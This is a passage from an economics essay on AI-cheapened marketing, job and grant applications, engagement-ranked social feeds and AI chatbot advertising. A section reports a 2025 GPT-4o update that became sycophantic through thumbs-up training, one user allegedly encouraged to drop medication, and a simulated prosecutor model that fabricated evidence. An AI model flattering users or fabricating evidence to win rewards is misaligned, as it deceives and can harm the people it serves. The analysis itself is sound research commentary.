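Cigarette companies did eventually compete more on price. According to the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2021* (2023), the major companies spent $8.06 billion on marketing that year, 86% of it on price discounts. Discounts take customers from rivals, as advertisements do, but they also save buyers money. Later taxes, lawsuits and advertising restrictions contributed to this shift, so it can't be attributed to the 1971 ban alone.

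### Where the prize looks most fixed

Advertising took most from rivals in settings where buyers already knew what was on offer:

| Setting | What buyers knew | Outcome | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing searches for a brand | The brand's name | Clicks | Brand loses 6–15% of traffic if it has no advertisement at the top |
| US painkillers | Long-established brands | Estimated profit | Named rival loses up to $2 per dollar spent |
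| US cigarettes | Long-established brands | Profits and share prices | Disputed |
| Two online marketplaces | Little about Firm Vary | Signups | No detectable loss to the closest rival |
| Restaurants on an Indian website | Little about most restaurants | Telephone number lookups | Each gains about 4% |

This pattern fits the view that advertising is worth more when it gives people new information, but there are only five cases, and they measure different outcomes in different markets. Clicks overstate how many customers ads take from rivals, because many people who click turn back. Signups and telephone lookups are closer to sales but don't reflect prices. Profits do reflect prices, but they can rise because customers are worse informed.

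A better product may also get started by taking customers from established firms. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that older, better-known cereals gained market share at the expense of newer ones under Quebec's ban on advertising to children. Newer websites also lost traffic when the search engine made advertisements less prominent. A cheap AI writing tool could therefore be useful to an unknown company even if it would be wasteful for two famous painkiller brands.

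### An experiment that counts every rival's sales

Comparing towns where every seller has an AI tool with towns where none does would show the tool's effect when all sellers have it, but measuring rivals' losses also requires towns where only some sellers have it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on getting pages cited by AI systems, recommends experiments in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of pages use a technique. The same design would work for shops. Suppose many towns each have four kettle shops that start with 100 buyers apiece. Researchers randomly decide how many shops in each town get an AI tool, and which ones. The table shows average buyers per shop if the tool makes a shop's advertisements twice as persuasive while the total number of buyers stays fixed, and if it instead brings each adopter 25 new buyers without taking any from other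 shops.

| Shops with the tool | Fixed market: with tool | Fixed market: without | Growing market: with tool | Growing market: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| One | 160 | 80 | 125 | 100 |
| Two | 133 | 67 | 125 | 100 |
| Three | 114 | 57 | 125 | 100 |
| All four | 100 | – | 125 | – |

In any town where only some shops have the tool, those shops do better than the others in both cases. Researchers would have to compare towns to see that the adopters' gain shrinks to nothing in the fixed market. They would also have to record prices, advertising budgets and returned goods, and run the trial long enough for shops to react to one another.

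Nobody seems to have published a field experiment that measures rivals' losses from AI-made advertising. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found higher sales in randomised trials of several AI tools on one large retail platform, but it could not attribute all of the increase to market expansion and did not measure how competitors responded. The nearest test is C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark of techniques for getting pages cited by AI systems, which found that a technique's benefit could shrink as more competitors adopted it. The benchmark measures AI citations, which are limited in number by design, and does not measure what people buy.

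A large shopping or advertising platform could run the missing experiment more easily than anyone else. It already has sales data on competing sellers, which Golden and Horton could get only because two companies merged, and it can decide which sellers get a new tool first. But a platform that sells both the tool and the advertising space might not want to publish a finding that its customers' gains cancel out.

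## Job and grant applications after writing became cheap

Data on job and grant applications come close to covering every competitor, because a hiring website or research funder records every submission and its outcome. No advertising experiment has followed every rival's sales. The number of jobs or grants changes little in the short run however well people write, so one applicant's success is largely another's loss. Making applications easier to write can waste applicants' time and make it harder for employers and funders to choose the right person.

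### How a letter can reveal ability

A costly signal is an action that reveals something about the people who take it, because copying it would take others too much money or effort. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973, and most later work on it concerned education. A carefully written application can also be a costly signal.

Suppose two people apply for a job that pays $100. The abler one would do work worth $200 to the employer, and the other would do work worth $120. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes the abler applicant $20 worth of effort, because she quickly sees what the job requires, and takes the other $60 worth. The employer can't observe ability, so it hires whoever sends a tailored letter and picks at random if both do.

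The more able applicant writes a letter. If the other applicant wrote one too, he would have an even chance of earning $100, which isn't worth $60 of effort, so he doesn't write one. The employer therefore hires the right person, even if nothing in the letter proves her ability. If AI then writes such letters with no effort from the applicants, both send one and the employer has to guess which of them is more able.

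| Average gain | Letters take effort | Letters are free |
|---|---|---|
| Abler applicant | $80 | $50 |
| Other applicant | $0 | $50 |
| Employer | $100 | $60 |
| Total | $180 | $160 |

Free letters save $20 of effort, but the employer gets work worth $40 less on average. If the weaker applicant's work were worth $180, the employer would lose only $10, and free letters would be an improvement overall. Losing the signal does net harm only when the employer loses more from choosing worse applicants than the saved effort is worth.

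If AI only halved the effort of writing, the employer could expect letters twice as detailed, and both applicants would work as hard as before, as in the Tullock formula. But once writing takes no effort, the employer can't use detail to tell the two applicants apart.

### What changed on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The paper compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

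To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score each proposal against the job post on nine questions, from 0 to 2 each. Five questions covered fit with the job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same freelancer scored zero on fit. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

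Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring (a typical distance from the average) improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the price by $26 did, when the average price was $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it showed that a freelancer had spent time on the application, and those who spent more time were more likely to complete the job.

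After ChatGPT's release, employers became much less willing to pay extra for freelancers who tailored their proposals to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer they hired would complete it. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less time to write.

The number of applications also grew:

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
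|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Average time per application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Chance that an application wins (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |
| Chance that a job leads to a hire (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |

Applicants together spent about 43 minutes on each job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after it, based on multiplying the number of applications by the average time per application. The total seems to have risen by more than half, although each application took less time and employers hired no more often. The estimate is rough because many applications had no usable record of time, and the later average covers only jobs posted from late March 2024.

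Part of the increase came from a larger pool of freelancers, with about 46% more applying in the later period. Each also sent 23% more applications on average. Freelancers who had never been hired on the website sent 21% of applications, up from 13%. These changes fit what the contest models predict when entry gets easier, but AI may not have caused all of them. The website's own tool wrote 14% of the later applications, and Galdin and Silbert couldn't tell how many people used other AI tools. Layoffs elsewhere could also have brought in new applicants.

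### A simulated market without proposals

These records don't measure the ability of the people hired after ChatGPT. To estimate how hiring might change, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals, so that employers could judge applicants only by price and visible record. In the simulation, the most able fifth of freelancers win jobs 19% less often, and the least able fifth win them 14% more often. More able freelancers tend to require higher pay, so they do worse when competition depends more on price.

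Average pay falls by 5% in the simulation. Freelancers' total gains fall by 4%, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Employers' gains rise by less than 1%, because lower pay slightly more than makes up for weaker hires. The two groups' combined gains fall by only 1%, so the main effect is to move work from more able freelancers to less able ones.

The model estimates ability partly from the effort people put into applications, so it would rate a skilled programmer who hates writing proposals as less able. It also doesn't let employers replace proposals with something else, such as a short paid test, so it may overstate the loss. In the actual data, the average winning price fell by about 5%, as in the simulation, though other changes could explain that. The share of jobs completed barely changed, but that share doesn't measure the quality of the work.

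### An AI letter writer for some members

Freelancer.com introduced an AI cover letter tool without warning in April 2023. Members could generate a letter for any job with one click, and employers couldn't see who had used the tool. Only members on plans costing at least $8.95 a month had access. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared how results changed for members with and without access, using 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's keywords matched the job post.

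Using the tool raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, about half the pre-launch average of 7%. But the estimate was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the effect faded after two months. The results for job offers were too imprecise to show whether the tool helped.

After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation with offers fell by 79%. Employers relied slightly more on freelancers' review scores from past jobs. The tool improved the weakest writers' letters about twice as much as the best writers', so employers could infer less about an applicant from a well-tailored letter.

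Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or interviewing. If the tool didn't increase the total number of callbacks, any extra callbacks its users received would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Members with access to the tool, whether or not they used it, had a callback rate 0.43 percentage points higher than members without access. Those with access sent 85% of all applications. If the total numbers of callbacks and applications were fixed, the tool would have raised their callback rate by less than 0.1 points and lowered the rate for members without access by nearly 0.4. Most of the measured advantage would then be the other group's loss, which was also possible in the trial of Meta's advertising tool.

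Most people sent the AI's letters with little or no editing. Those who wrote well before the tool arrived edited more, and the same person was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on a draft. Effort may therefore still be informative, although people may also edit more carefully when a job suits them.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI help did not increase interview invitations. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written without it. These results may not differ much from those of Cui and colleagues, who found that AI improved letters but had an uncertain and short-lived effect on callbacks.

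### When help with writing improves the choice

Poor writing doesn't always mean poor work. A good programmer may make spelling mistakes in a second language, and an employer who rejects her for them loses a good worker. In such cases, AI that corrects the applicant's spelling makes the employer's choice more accurate.

Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton tested a writing aid of this kind in a similar online labour market. According to Cui and colleagues, the software mainly corrected spelling and grammar. It improved jobseekers' employment outcomes without affecting employers' satisfaction, which should have fallen if the mistakes had been a useful warning of poor work. However, some jobseekers who had the software's help may have taken jobs from equally good people who didn't.

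The software wasn't generative AI and couldn't make someone who hadn't read a job post look as if they had. In a 2024 experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, which Cui and colleagues also describe, generative AI made employers and investors less accurate at judging job applications and startup pitches. The evaluators knew which applicants had used AI, whereas real employers usually don't. The two experiments are compatible because correcting grammar hides differences that matter little for most jobs, while writing the whole application can hide who understands the work.

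Employers can respond by relying more on past work, but this favours people who already have a track record. Past work may also be a poor replacement for written applications. In Galdin and Silbert's model of the market before ChatGPT, visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in freelancers' ability.

In a 2025 study by Wiles and Horton, AI help with writing job posts led employers to post more jobs but did not increase the number of matches. Applicants may therefore spend more time on jobs that nobody gets.

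### More applications for fewer grants

Grant applications are longer than freelancers' proposals, and the sums at stake are much larger. The European Research Council (ERC) offers early-career scientists Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million over five years. According to UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition*, the ERC received 4,807 proposals for the 2026 round and could fund 8.8% of them. The 2027 round, which closed in October 2026, drew 7,710. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the ERC will award 373 grants, down from 421.

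There are now about 21 proposals per grant, up from 11. AI would have to cut the average time spent on a proposal by 45% to keep the total writing time per grant constant. Some review panels must now assess more than 250 proposals, compared with 50 to 150 before, and the ERC no longer requires them to discuss every project in depth.

Other funders have also seen large increases. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how science is funded and run, collected figures from 12 funders. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

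Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) adds that the share of applications below the quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. The research itself may have improved, but Geraint Rees, who led the RoRI study with James Wilsdon, suspects that only the writing did. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees argues that AI improves the worst proposals but not the best, which makes excellent ideas harder to tell from acceptable ones.

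Reviewers had trouble judging applications even before ChatGPT. *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), an article about grant lotteries on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes a 2018 study in which 43 reviewers scored the same 25 US grant applications and hardly agreed at all. If written proposals were already a weak guide to quality, reviewers lose less information when applicants use AI to write them.

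### How much of the rise is due to AI

Rees and Wilsdon think AI explains a significant part of the increase but say that nobody can yet measure its share. The ERC can't tell how much of the text it receives AI wrote, and its latest jump in applications has another obvious cause. According to BayFOR's *ERC Work Programme 2027*, researchers can now apply for a Starting Grant up to ten years after their doctorate. The previous window ran from two to seven years after it, so the eligible period has doubled.

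The ERC's other schemes are a better comparison because their latest rounds took place before any such change. The growth rates below come from the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025), ERC (2026) and The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

| ERC grant | Intended for | Growth in the previous round | Growth in the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
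| Starting | Early-career researchers | 22% | 60% |
| Consolidator | Mid-career researchers | About a third | Slight fall |
| Advanced | Established researchers | 31% | 4% |
| Synergy | Small groups | 30% | 34% |

AI alone probably did not cause the growth, because Consolidator and Advanced applications levelled off while AI tools kept improving, though this may be because most researchers who wanted to apply had already done so by 2025. Cuts to national research budgets could also have contributed to the increases by leaving more people looking for European money. Daily Baltic reports that some scientists in the United States have begun applying to the ERC for the same reason. The 22% rise in Starting Grant applications before the rule change is more plausible evidence of AI's influence than the 60% rise after it, though budget cuts could also help explain the earlier rise.

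Individual applicants may have good reason to use AI. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined funded and rejected proposals from two large US universities to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and estimated from the text how much AI had contributed. At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, even among proposals from the same investigator. The paper found no link between AI use and funding at NSF.

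The NIH result might arise because researchers used AI more on proposals they had also prepared better in other ways. If AI did cause the result, applicants who avoided AI would have lost money to those who used it. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that proposals with more AI use tended to be less original, so society might lose too.

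### Limits on applications

In July 2025, NIH limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year and stopped considering applications substantially developed by AI. In announcing the policy, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round.

NIH's limit of six applications a year affects very few applicants. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% submitted more than six in 2024. Suppose 987 out of 1,000 applicants send an average of 1.5 applications each and the other 13 send ten each. The limit would then prevent 52 out of about 1,600 applications, or 3%. The limit may be more useful for stopping many other applicants from sending 40 applications each in future.

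Applications have kept rising since the limit took effect. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 for the round that ended in May 2026. More than 35,000 were already under review for the January 2027 round before the small-business deadlines had passed. There might have been more without the limit. NIH doesn't name AI as a cause, and researchers have another reason to keep applying. NIH made fewer awards in 2025 and fewer still in 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) from AAMC, the association of US medical schools. To cope with the applications, NIH review panels now discuss about a third of them in most meetings, down from half.

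The ERC already had a stricter rule. University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme* explains that applicants can normally submit only one proposal a year, and that those with low scores in recent rounds can't reapply. Applications rose anyway, because a limit per person can't prevent more people from applying. It also doesn't limit the work that goes into each proposal. A scientist who saves two weeks by using AI may spend them improving the one proposal she can submit. Without records of applicants' working time, nobody can tell whether either funder's limits have reduced wasted effort.

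Rees and Wilsdon oppose bans on AI-written proposals because funders can't enforce them and detection tools wrongly flag many applicants. They suggest putting more weight on researchers' past work, but also warn against concentrating money on people who have already succeeded. Newcomers on Freelancer.com face the same danger.

Some funders have turned to lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation can draw lots among proposals that reviewers can't separate, while the British Academy draws lots among all proposals that pass a quality threshold. This spares reviewers from ranking nearly equal proposals, but applicants still have to write full proposals. Lotteries may also attract more applicants. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* finds that a threshold followed by a lottery produces the most total effort when reviewers judge accurately, because people who would have no chance in a strict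 ranking decide to compete. Huxiu reports that applications to the British Academy's scheme rose by about 70%, which fits this prediction, although AI was spreading at the same time and may have contributed.

A lottery saves applicants more work if it is held before they write full proposals. According to Huxiu, a German foundation draws lots to decide who may submit a full application, and this cut the estimated cost of reviewing by about 68%. If 100 researchers want ten grants and a draw lets 30 of them apply, 70 don't have to write a full proposal. But the researcher with the best idea has only a 30% chance of getting it read.

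## Studies of platforms that compete for engagement

Social media platforms and chatbots compete for people's limited time, so an extra minute spent on one may be taken from a rival. Many of them are free to use and earn their money from advertisements, which makes that minute valuable to their owners. Whether users lose from this competition depends on whether they value what holds their attention.

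### How a ranking system builds a feed

When someone opens a social media app, a ranking system predicts how they would react to each post it could show. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

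The system then uses the predictions to rank posts. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply, whether furious or delighted, counts for 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. An insulting political post has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54 and appears first.

People also engage with things they would rather not have seen. Someone who opens an app to check one message and stays for 40 minutes has produced a lot of engagement, whether or not they are glad they stayed. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. The impulsive side can keep the user scrolling after the reflective side would have stopped, so a change that increases viewing time may leave the user worse off. One possible remedy is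 to train the ranking on whether people come back, because opening an app again is usually more deliberate than watching the next video.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed ranked by engagement, using a browser extension, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

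| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but it selected political tweets that they said they wanted less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed, so time spent was a poor guide to what they thought of its political tweets.

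The researchers also built each person a feed of the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely solved this problem. But the researchers could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and engagement ranking had already selected half of them.

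The effects may not last, since experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political polarisation. Neither those experiments nor the audit could measure how people change what they write once they learn what the ranking rewards, as the language models did in the simulated social media tests. The audit also can't show whether competition led Twitter to rank tweets this way, because a platform without rivals would also earn more from longer visits.

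### Paying for everyone to leave

Even a deliberate decision to use an app doesn't show that the user is better off because it exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied US college students in 2023, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked how much the students would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer would set the offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was at least the amount they had asked for. Students had no reason to exaggerate, since asking for too much could only lose them an offer they would have accepted.

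The researchers then described a much larger deactivation involving all participating students at the same university:

| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other students are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user was therefore $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app. Leaving alone would make that user another $55 worse off, for a total loss of $79. The $55 that users avoid losing by staying is a defensive gain, like the second rival's gain from buying the AI tool in the adoption game. Users were divided, with about 60% of TikTok users but only 46% of Instagram users willing to pay for everyone to leave.

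*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that including non-users raises the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

There are several reasons to doubt the exact amounts. The researchers promised to run the large deactivation only if they recruited more than two thirds of a university's students, but the survey company's panel included only 7% of students at the average college in the sample. Students in the Instagram study still thought the deactivation had about a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations.

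Choosing the large deactivation also meant that the researchers would pay the other students whatever they required, so some participants may have chosen it out of generosity. Students also valued map apps less when asked about everyone losing them, although few people fear missing out on a map. Something other than fear of missing out, such as generosity, may therefore have lowered the answers for social media too. The value of maps stayed well above zero, so the method doesn't always produce a negative answer, but Instagram's $6 is small enough for such a bias to matter.

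Selection also affects these results. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall figure of about 47%.

On the same survey question, only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok. Instagram therefore looks like the worse trap by the survey answers, while TikTok looks worse by the payments. A month without an app on campus is different from a world without it, but the disagreement makes it hard to say which platform does more harm. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have an interest in the result.

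This kind of trap doesn't require rival platforms, because the pressure comes from other users. A single platform can profit from it by putting people who don't join at a disadvantage. For example, people without an account can't see comments on TikTok or full threads on X. According to the 2026 policy brief, splitting the market among more platforms may therefore not help.

### What a rival adds in theory

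*Addictive Platforms* models companies that can make a service less worth joining but harder to put down. Suppose a commuter has 60 minutes a day for apps. If she uses only one, it already gets all 60 minutes, so making it more addictive would gain the company nothing and might lead her to delete it. If she splits her time equally between two apps, one might get 45 minutes by becoming more addictive. If both become more addictive, each gets 30 minutes again, and both are worse for her.

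Competition gives a platform a reason to improve its app, because users can leave for a rival. But in the model, competition lowers quality when attention is scarce. If people have plenty of spare time, even a platform with no rivals can gain minutes by being addictive, so competition makes less difference. Limiting use may help in the model, because a platform gains less from being addictive if its users can't stay longer.

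Competition for users' time can also benefit users. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a case in which a competitor of Instagram switches to extremely addictive content, which keeps people on longer but makes them less willing to return. Instagram may respond by showing fewer advertisements, and people may even end up using it more than before.

### What happened when apps arrived or disappeared

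The best evidence on rivalry for time comes from an antitrust case. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram had a monopoly in a market that excluded TikTok and YouTube. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this after examining how people's use changed when an app arrived or became unavailable:

| Event | Effect on rivals |
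|---|---|
| TikTok grows in the United States | People with TikTok use Facebook 17–26% less, by Meta's estimate in 2021 |
| India bans TikTok in 2020 | After nine months, time is up over 60% on Facebook and 150% on Instagram (comparison countries: no change and 25%) |
| Meta's apps fail for several hours in 2021 | TikTok gains the most use, followed by YouTube |
| TikTok goes offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025 | Use rises by 58% or 72% on Instagram and 10% or 12% on Facebook, depending on the measure |

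In an experiment with 6,000 people, Meta's expert paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two thirds. Among those paid to use Instagram less, TikTok's share of the freed time was 2.7 times its usual share of their phone use. Much of this evidence came from Meta, which had a reason to show that it faced strong competition, but the outages and the Indian ban support the same conclusion.

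Rivalry also changed what people saw. Meta added Reels, a feed of short videos chosen by AI, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to stop users from leaving for TikTok. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on posts from friends. The District Court also attributed the shift away from friends' posts to faster mobile data, better recommendation algorithms and friend lists that no longer matched people's real friends.

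It is less clear whether the change made users worse off. The judge, James Boasberg, found it "impossible to believe" that people would prefer the apps of a decade ago, according to Tech Policy Press. He may be right about one person choosing an app today, but the student experiments show why such a choice can't settle whether people are better off overall.

The evidence in the case shows that platforms take time from one another and copy successful designs, but not that rivalry makes them rank posts in a way users would reject. Meta suddenly lost a major rival in India, so the country would be a good place to test whether competition makes feeds more addictive. But the evidence measured time on the apps, not how Meta ranked posts or how satisfied people were.

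### How fixed viewing time is

Someone who leaves an app has little reason to try another if their friends stay behind, but if everyone leaves, the group may move together. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 young TikTok users in January 2025, as a US ban on the app approached. They asked how much users would need to be paid to give up another app. If they alone had to leave TikTok, the share who valued Instagram more than before exceeded the share who valued it less by 14 percentage points. Under a national ban, the difference was 48 points. For Snapchat, the difference rose from about zero to 15 points.

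The researchers also analysed a challenge in which more than 800 University of Chicago students limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, their time on other social apps rose by 8.6 minutes. In earlier studies of people who quit alone, only 9% to 41% of the time they freed up went to other social apps. The Chicago challenge had no control group, so something else might explain part of the increase. Nomo supplied data for the study, and two of the researchers own shares in the company.

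If the 86% figure is roughly right, a platform that made its feed less absorbing would mostly lose its users' time to rivals, so each platform would have a reason not to act alone. A limit on only two apps would also share the weakness of the 1971 cigarette advertising ban, after which companies moved much of their spending to other media.

Total time on these platforms can still grow. EMARKETER's *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* gives daily averages for US adults in 2023 of 35 minutes on YouTube, 38 on Meta's apps and 19 on TikTok. EMARKETER forecasts 44, 38 and 18 minutes in 2027, which would raise the total from 92 minutes to 100. Only one of YouTube's nine extra minutes could come from TikTok's decline, so the other eight would have to come from television, other apps or other activities.

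### Chatbots that flatter their users

A chatbot can raise engagement by telling people what they want to hear. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward had weakened an existing check on sycophancy. As with Twitter's ranking, training on immediate reactions produced results that many users didn't want on reflection.

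INET links the update to a user who cut ties with friends and family and whom ChatGPT encouraged to give up an anti-anxiety medication. A single case can't show how often such harm occurred or how much the update contributed to it. INET also treats the episode as an example of harmful competition between AI companies, but offers no evidence that competition caused it. A company without competitors could train on the same ratings, just as the simulated prosecutor learned to fabricate evidence without an opponent.

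Advertising wasn't necessary either, because ChatGPT didn't yet carry any. A company that sells subscriptions also benefits when people enjoy a conversation and return, so it can have a reason to offer a chatbot that flatters its users even without advertising.

### Advertisements in AI assistants

By May 2026, AI companies had made different choices about advertising. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, report that OpenAI placed labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its Free and Go plans. Microsoft placed them below Copilot's answers, and Google placed them above and below its AI search summaries and, in some countries, within them. Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers.

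OpenAI likewise says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. No published study seems to have compared the answers, or users' satisfaction with them, before and after advertising began. The experiments that Qiu and Mei cite tested a different design, with the advertisement written into the answer itself. Users often didn't notice the advertisement, and in some cases rated these answers at least as helpful as ones without advertising. These results show that a company could advertise this way without many users noticing, but they aren't evidence that companies do, and Qiu and Mei know of no public system that auctions space inside the text of an answer.

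Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model when an AI company should show an advertisement to someone who doesn't subscribe. The company compares the money the advertisement earns now with the long-term value of an answer without one, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The chance that a user reads the answer instead of going elsewhere is

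eᵛ / (eᵛ + eʷ)

where v is how attractive the answer is and w is how attractive the alternative is. Suppose v is 2 without an advertisement and 1 with one. If the user reads the answer, the advertisement earns 2 cents, while an advertising-free answer is worth 1.5 cents in future income. A better rival raises w from 0 to 1.

| | Chance of reading, with ad | Chance of reading, no ad | Expected value, with ad | Expected value, no ad |
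|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rival | 73% | 88% | 1.46 cents | 1.32 cents |
| Strong rival | 50% | 73% | 1.00 cent | 1.10 cents |

The company shows the advertisement when its rival is weak and leaves it out when the rival is strong. In the paper's simulations, heavy advertising earns more at first but loses the company users and subscribers later. Here competition protects users, which is the opposite of INET's prediction.

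This protection depends on how much users mind advertisements, and Facebook's users seem to mind little. According to the District Court, people who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on Facebook. Fewer than 0.01% of users bought the ad-free versions that Meta sells in Europe for €5.99 to €7.99 a month. People may be less tolerant of advertising in a conversation about their health or finances, but this needs measuring. Competition would also do little against influence that users can't see, because they would have little reason to switch, like the naive users in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

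### More videos for the same viewing time

AI recommended the videos in the Meta case but did not make them. No published study seems to have measured whether AI-made posts and videos increase total viewing time, or whether viewers are more satisfied with feeds that include them. Some of the effects can still be worked out with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a viewer has time for one video, and her rating of any video is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If a ranking system finds the video she would rate highest, her rating will average 90 when there are nine to choose from and 99 when there are 99. AI could therefore benefit her by adding variety, but another elevenfold increase in the number of videos would raise the average by less than one point. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) measures the benefit of a new platform in the same way, by how far its best item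 exceeds the best one already available. The paper's model also includes platforms that misreport the quality of their items, which can distort the user's choice.

The creators gain no viewing time as a group. With 99 videos instead of nine, each video has a 1% chance of being watched instead of 11%, so creators who use AI to make more videos may only be keeping their share of viewing time from shrinking.

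The viewer's gain also depends on how the ranking system chooses videos. If it picks the one most likely to keep her watching, and that likelihood is unrelated to how she would rate the video, her ratings will average 50 however many videos there are. In practice the two are probably related, since Twitter's users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. But that feed did worse than the chronological one for political tweets, so a larger supply of those could give the ranking system more posts that people react to but don't want.

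## Spending data: whether savings return as more marketing

If AI has made marketing cheaper, firms may have kept the savings or put them back into marketing. Platforms' financial reports show how much advertisers pay for users' attention, but total spending is hard to interpret as evidence for either.

### What each explanation predicts

When AI halved the cost of an advertisement, the two kettle shops ran twice as many and spent the same amount. Other markets could respond differently:

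| Explanation | Marketing budgets | Advertisements | Total sales of all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure contest | Unchanged | More | Unchanged |
| Market expansion | Unchanged or higher | More | Higher |
| Genuine saving | Lower | About the same | Unchanged |

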